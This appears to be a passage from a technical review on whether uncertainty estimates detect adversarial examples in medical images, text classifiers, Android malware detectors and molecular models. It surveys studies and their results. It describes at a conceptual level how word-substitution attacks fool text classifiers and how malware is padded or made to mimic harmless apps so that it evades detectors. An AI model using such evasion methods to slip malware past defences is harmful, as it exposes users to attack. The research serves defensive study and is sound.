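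Training on mirrored copies of images is a common way to get more out of a small dataset. A network that learned mirror invariance from chest X-rays would assign the same uncertainty to a reversed file as to a correct one, so it would not flag an accidental reversal that might lead a doctor to treat the wrong lung.

Konz and Mazurowski measured how much attacks harm the networks and did not test whether uncertainty detects them, but their results suggest one reason to expect that detection is difficult. If a small lesion separates two confident diagnoses, a network must be certain about both scans and become uncertain within the short distance between them.

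### Text

Language models and text classifiers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a vector called its embedding. A word cannot change slightly, the way a pixel can change by 1/255. An attacker can calculate a harmful direction for an embedding, but a small step in that direction usually gives a vector that belongs to no token. Attacks on text therefore replace whole words or characters, and keep the change "small" by replacing few of them or by preserving the meaning.

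In text, the closest counterpart to shifting a photograph is swapping a word for a synonym. This often preserves the label but changes the density. For example, people rarely write "powerful tea", although it means much the same as "strong tea".

Invariance to synonym swaps is only approximate, and the errors add up. If each swap has a 99% chance of preserving the label, independently of the others, 20 swaps preserve it with a probability of only 82%. A chain of synonyms can also change the meaning. "Fair" can mean "just", and "just" can mean "only", but "only" cannot replace "fair" in "a fair price". A classifier that was invariant to every such swap would have to treat all three words alike. An attacker also has many combinations to search. If each of 20 words has four possible replacements, there are about 95 trillion versions of the text.

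It is also less clear that text lies on a manifold than that images do. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the token embeddings of four open language models in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. They counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. As with neighbouring images, how fast this count grows with r depends on the dimension. On an evenly filled manifold, the logarithm of the count plotted against log r is a straight line whose slope is the dimension, so a significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold.

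They also tested a looser hypothesis, that the tokens form a fibre bundle, which can have fewer dimensions at larger distances. A thick cable, for example, is three-dimensional at close range but nearly one-dimensional from far away. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as r increases but cannot rise.

All four models (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B) failed the manifold test at a significance level of 0.001, and all except Pythia6.9B also failed the fibre bundle test. The irregular tokens were mostly word fragments or tokens that can appear only at the start of a word. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have the same set of tokens, but their irregularities differed significantly, so the irregularities depend on training as well as on language.

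The test assumes a limit on curvature, so a very sharply curved manifold could fail it too. More importantly, a defence for text depends on the structure of natural sentences rather than single tokens. Robinson and colleagues argue that if single tokens do not form a manifold, then sequences of w tokens and sequences of w − 1 tokens cannot both form one. The underlying lemma holds for smooth surfaces, but they state it for arbitrary topological spaces, where it is false. In 1959 Bing described a space that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is one. Their argument also covers all possible sequences, nearly all of which are nonsense. Natural text is a tiny part of that space and could be more or less regular than the whole.

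Detectors of attacked text can estimate density or uncertainty from a network's internal values before the network produces an answer. Yoo and Jang (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, built a benchmark from four word-replacement attacks, four datasets and four models. Their detector, which uses density estimation, had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations. This is good evidence that density is a better signal than the alternatives they tried, but weaker evidence of security, because a fixed collection of attacked texts doesn't include attacks designed to evade a new detector.

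*ADDMU* (2022) studies attacks that continue past the decision boundary until the classifier is confident in the wrong label, and reports that earlier detectors performed poorly on them. Its detector combines a measure of data uncertainty with the variance of the outputs under Monte Carlo dropout, on the assumption that both are large for attacked text.

When a model is confidently wrong, this variance must be small, and so must the mutual information. If the average probability of the wrong label is 0.99, the variance is at most 0.0099.

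### Malware

A malware detector decides whether a program is malicious, usually from a list of features such as the permissions an Android app requests. An attacker has to change the program so that it evades the detector but still does its damage. Most arbitrary changes would break the program. The valid transformations are those that preserve what it does, such as adding code that never runs.

Edits to malware can be large because users don't normally see a program's unused code, whereas pixel attacks have to stay small so that people won't notice them. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), padding a program with useless sections or system calls can alter almost any static feature, meaning one that a detector reads without running the program.

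In the worst case, the attacker can give malware the same features as a harmless program. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) points out that no learning algorithm can then tell the two apart. Uncertainty cannot help, because each sampled network receives the same input for both programs and so gives the same output for both. If harmless programs with those features are common in the training data, the networks will also classify the malware as harmless with high confidence.

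The Flash study splits the damage from an attack into a part that retraining can remove and a part that comes from the detector's features. Suppose an attack raises a detector's error rate from 2% to 60%, and the best possible retraining on attacked programs reduces it to 35%. Retraining then removes 25 percentage points of the damage, and only better features can remove the other 33.

A monotonic detector gives better protection because adding a feature can never make a program look less malicious, so padding cannot hide malware. This is a one-sided form of invariance, because padding may still make a harmless program look malicious. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* proves that any robust detector amounts to a monotonic detector applied to suitable features. However, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) note in *PAD* that monotonic detectors tend to lose considerable accuracy and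 do not stop attacks that both add and remove features.

#### Uncertainty under shift and under attack

In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) combined four Android malware detectors with six ways of handling uncertainty and trained the resulting 24 versions on Drebin, a collection of 5,560 malicious and 42,333 harmless apps.

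Estimating uncertainty helped when the test apps came from a different collection than the training apps. The accuracy of one detector, DeepDrebin, fell from 99.3% to 64.0% in its ordinary version, but only to 82.7% with variational inference. Rejecting the apps with the most uncertain predictions generally improved the accuracy of the Bayesian versions and ensembles further. Uncertainty was less useful when detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, because accuracy declined but most versions still gave low uncertainty for most apps.

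For the attack, the researchers modified malicious apps to fool a substitute model for DeepDrebin, then ran the 1,100 resulting apps through all 24 versions. The table gives the share of these apps that each version still recognised as malware.

| Detector | Ordinary, before attack | Ordinary | Dropout | Variational | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 96.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
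| MultimodalNN | 97.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepDroid | 91.6% | 85.5% | 93.6% | 84.0% | 90.6% |
| Droidetec | 98.1% | 66.0% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 80.9% |

DeepDroid resisted the attack because it uses the sequence of instructions in an app, which the attack did not target. Its resistance therefore provides little evidence about uncertainty.

The zeros matter more because the detectors were almost completely certain of their wrong answers. Li and colleagues report an average error score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, of 33.22 for every DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN version in the table. This equals log₂(10¹⁰), so their software probably capped the score at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and practically every attacked app must have reached the cap. The entropy of the averaged prediction was then below a hundred-millionth of a bit. Mutual information cannot exceed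 this entropy, so no usable threshold on either measure would have caught these apps.

#### A more favourable result

In *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) assume that the programs in the training set occupy thin regions of feature space and that attackers exploit the space between them, where the model is uncertain. They do not measure these regions, and many of the features are either present or absent, so "manifold" is a loose description.

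One study trained networks on about 152,000 Android apps and used mutual information to separate attacked malware from harmless apps. One attack produced working apps, while another changed the features directly without having to produce a program. The table shows the AUROC when each attack could change up to 90 features.

| Method (ten sampled networks) | Working apps | Features changed directly |
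|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.631 | 0.159 |
| Variational inference | 0.747 | 0.168 |
| Ensemble | 0.892 | 0.543 |
| Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) | 0.973 | 0.979 |

SVGD trains ten networks together, with a term that pushes their weights apart so that they do not all settle on similar solutions. Its F1 score (which combines missed malware and false alarms) was 93.5% on unattacked apps, compared with 94.5% for an ordinary network.

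The two malware studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In the newer study, dropout and variational inference also failed badly, scoring far below 0.5 when the attack changed features directly. Its new claim is that networks forced to differ from each other can detect attacks, which fits Gal and Smith's explanation that dropout fails because its samples are too similar.

SVGD may not do as well against an adaptive attacker. The attacks were designed to make malware look harmless, not to make the networks agree. Doan and colleagues also seem to have used one set of working apps against all the methods, because generating them takes a lot of computation. An attacker could instead tailor apps to SVGD.

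Under two further attacks, detection became easier for every method as the limit rose from 5 changed features to 15. SVGD's AUROC under one of them rose from 0.980 to 0.999. An attacker who may change 15 features can also change only 5, so the best attack cannot become easier to detect when the limit rises. These attacks were therefore not the best available against the detector.

Even an AUROC of 0.973 may be too low for malware detection. If the uncertainty scores of harmless and attacked apps followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless apps would catch about 65% of the attacked ones. Results also varied between file types. On malicious PDF files, SVGD's AUROC was 0.821 with one attack limit and 0.926 with a slightly larger one.

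#### Learning which programs are unusual

PAD, the method of Li and colleagues, detects unusual programs without Bayesian averaging. It trains a second network to flag programs that fall outside the training distribution. For a flagged program, the system keeps the main detector's label if it is "malicious" but returns "not sure" if it is "harmless". This rule leaves fewer programs undecided than rejecting every unusual program would.

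The second network has a convex output, so if it accepts two points in feature space, it also accepts every point between them. Convexity makes it easier to prove that training converges but restricts the shape of the accepted region. On the concentric spheres, for instance, a convex region that contains the outer sphere must also contain everything inside that sphere.

Li and colleagues tested PAD on attacks that targeted both of its networks and on attacks that ignored the second one. Accuracy stayed at or above 81.18% under 30 attacks on Drebin and 83.45% under 27 attacks on another Android dataset. Without attacks, PAD lowered accuracy by less than 2.16%. This is stronger evidence than a test with non-adaptive attacks, but it does not isolate the effect of flagging unusual programs, because PAD also trains both networks on attacked malware.

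The exception was a mimicry attack, which makes malware resemble each of several harmless apps in turn and keeps a version that evades detection. It did more damage than the figures above when it had 30 harmless apps to copy on Drebin, or 10 on the other dataset. This would be expected from the Flash study, since the attack moves malware towards regions where harmless programs are common, and a detector that looks for unusual inputs is weakest there.

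Bayesian methods may also help a classifier label attacked inputs correctly, without rejecting any. Doan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, trained Bayesian networks on attacked malware and report a gain of up to 15% in this kind of robustness to stronger attacks, on a dataset of more than 20 million programs. Feng and colleagues had called for the same combination of adversarial training and Bayesian inference in vision.

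### Molecules and physical data

Rotating or moving an isolated molecule does not change its energy, and neither does renumbering its atoms. These invariances are exact, so a designer can build them into a network without guessing whether they hold for the data.

Label invariance under mirroring holds for a molecule's boiling point but not for its smell or toxicity. Many molecules differ from their mirror image as a left hand differs from a right hand. The two forms have the same boiling point, but they can act differently in the body, because the body's own molecules also come mostly in one of the two forms. One form of carvone smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway.

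A network that receives only a molecule's atoms and bonds, with no information about handedness, cannot distinguish the molecule's two mirror-image forms. If only one form is toxic, every sampled network still gives both the same prediction, so disagreement between the networks cannot reveal the mistake. The classifier that labels a 9 as a 6 has the same kind of false invariance.

Physical symmetries can also fail when the surroundings are not symmetric. A molecule's energy can depend on its orientation in a magnetic field, although the laws of physics are the same in every direction. A dataset may also break a symmetry if its creators store every molecule in a standard orientation.

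The positions of atoms in a molecule are an unusually clear example of a manifold. Butane has 14 atoms and therefore 42 position coordinates. Six of these describe where the whole molecule is and which way it faces, leaving 36 for its shape. Bond lengths and angles barely vary at room temperature, so most of the variation in shape comes from rotation around the three carbon–carbon bonds. The set of possible compounds, however, is discrete, because nothing lies halfway between a carbon atom and a nitrogen atom.

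For a molecule in equilibrium at temperature T, physics even gives the density of its shapes up to a constant:

p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/k_BT)

Here E is the energy, x is the atomic positions, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A shape with 10 k_BT more energy than another is about 22,000 times less probable. An isolated molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule rotates, so label invariance and density invariance both hold when energy is the label. Nobody can calculate such a density for photographs, so molecules would be useful for testing whether uncertainty follows density and how fast uncertainty rises away from the manifold.

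Most work on uncertainty for molecules has had a purpose other than adversarial defence. *Uncertainty quantification of molecular property prediction with Bayesian neural networks* (2019) applied these networks to molecules represented as graphs of atoms and bonds. Aleatoric uncertainty rose as the researchers added noise to the values of one property. In tests of biological activity and toxicity, predictions were more accurate for groups of molecules with lower uncertainty.

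These results support using uncertainty to screen ordinary predictions, but they do not show whether it works against attacks. The same is true of Choi and colleagues' finding that uncertainty was high for unusual molecules. A program that searches millions of compounds for the best predicted property has an effect similar to an attack, because it tends to select compounds whose quality the network overestimates. Testing whether uncertainty flags the compounds selected by such searches would therefore be useful even if no one ever attacks a chemistry model.

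### The four domains compared

| Domain | Is there a manifold? | Which transformations preserve the label? | Does uncertainty flag attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Estimated dimensions do not separate scans from natural images | It depends on the diagnosis; mirroring can reverse the affected side | Konz and Mazurowski tested vulnerability, not detection |
| Text | Robinson and colleagues reject one for the tokens of four models; natural sentences remain open | Synonym swaps, approximately | Density worked best in 29 of 30 comparisons by Yoo and Jang, on a fixed set of attacks |
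| Malware | Assumed, not measured | Edits that preserve the program's function, which can be large | Not with dropout or variational inference; SVGD did well in tests by Doan and colleagues with attacks aimed at the label |
| Molecules | Yes for the shapes of one molecule; the set of compounds is discrete | Rotation and movement of an isolated molecule, exactly; mirroring for some properties only | Untested in the 2019 study and in Choi and colleagues' work, which cover ordinary predictions |
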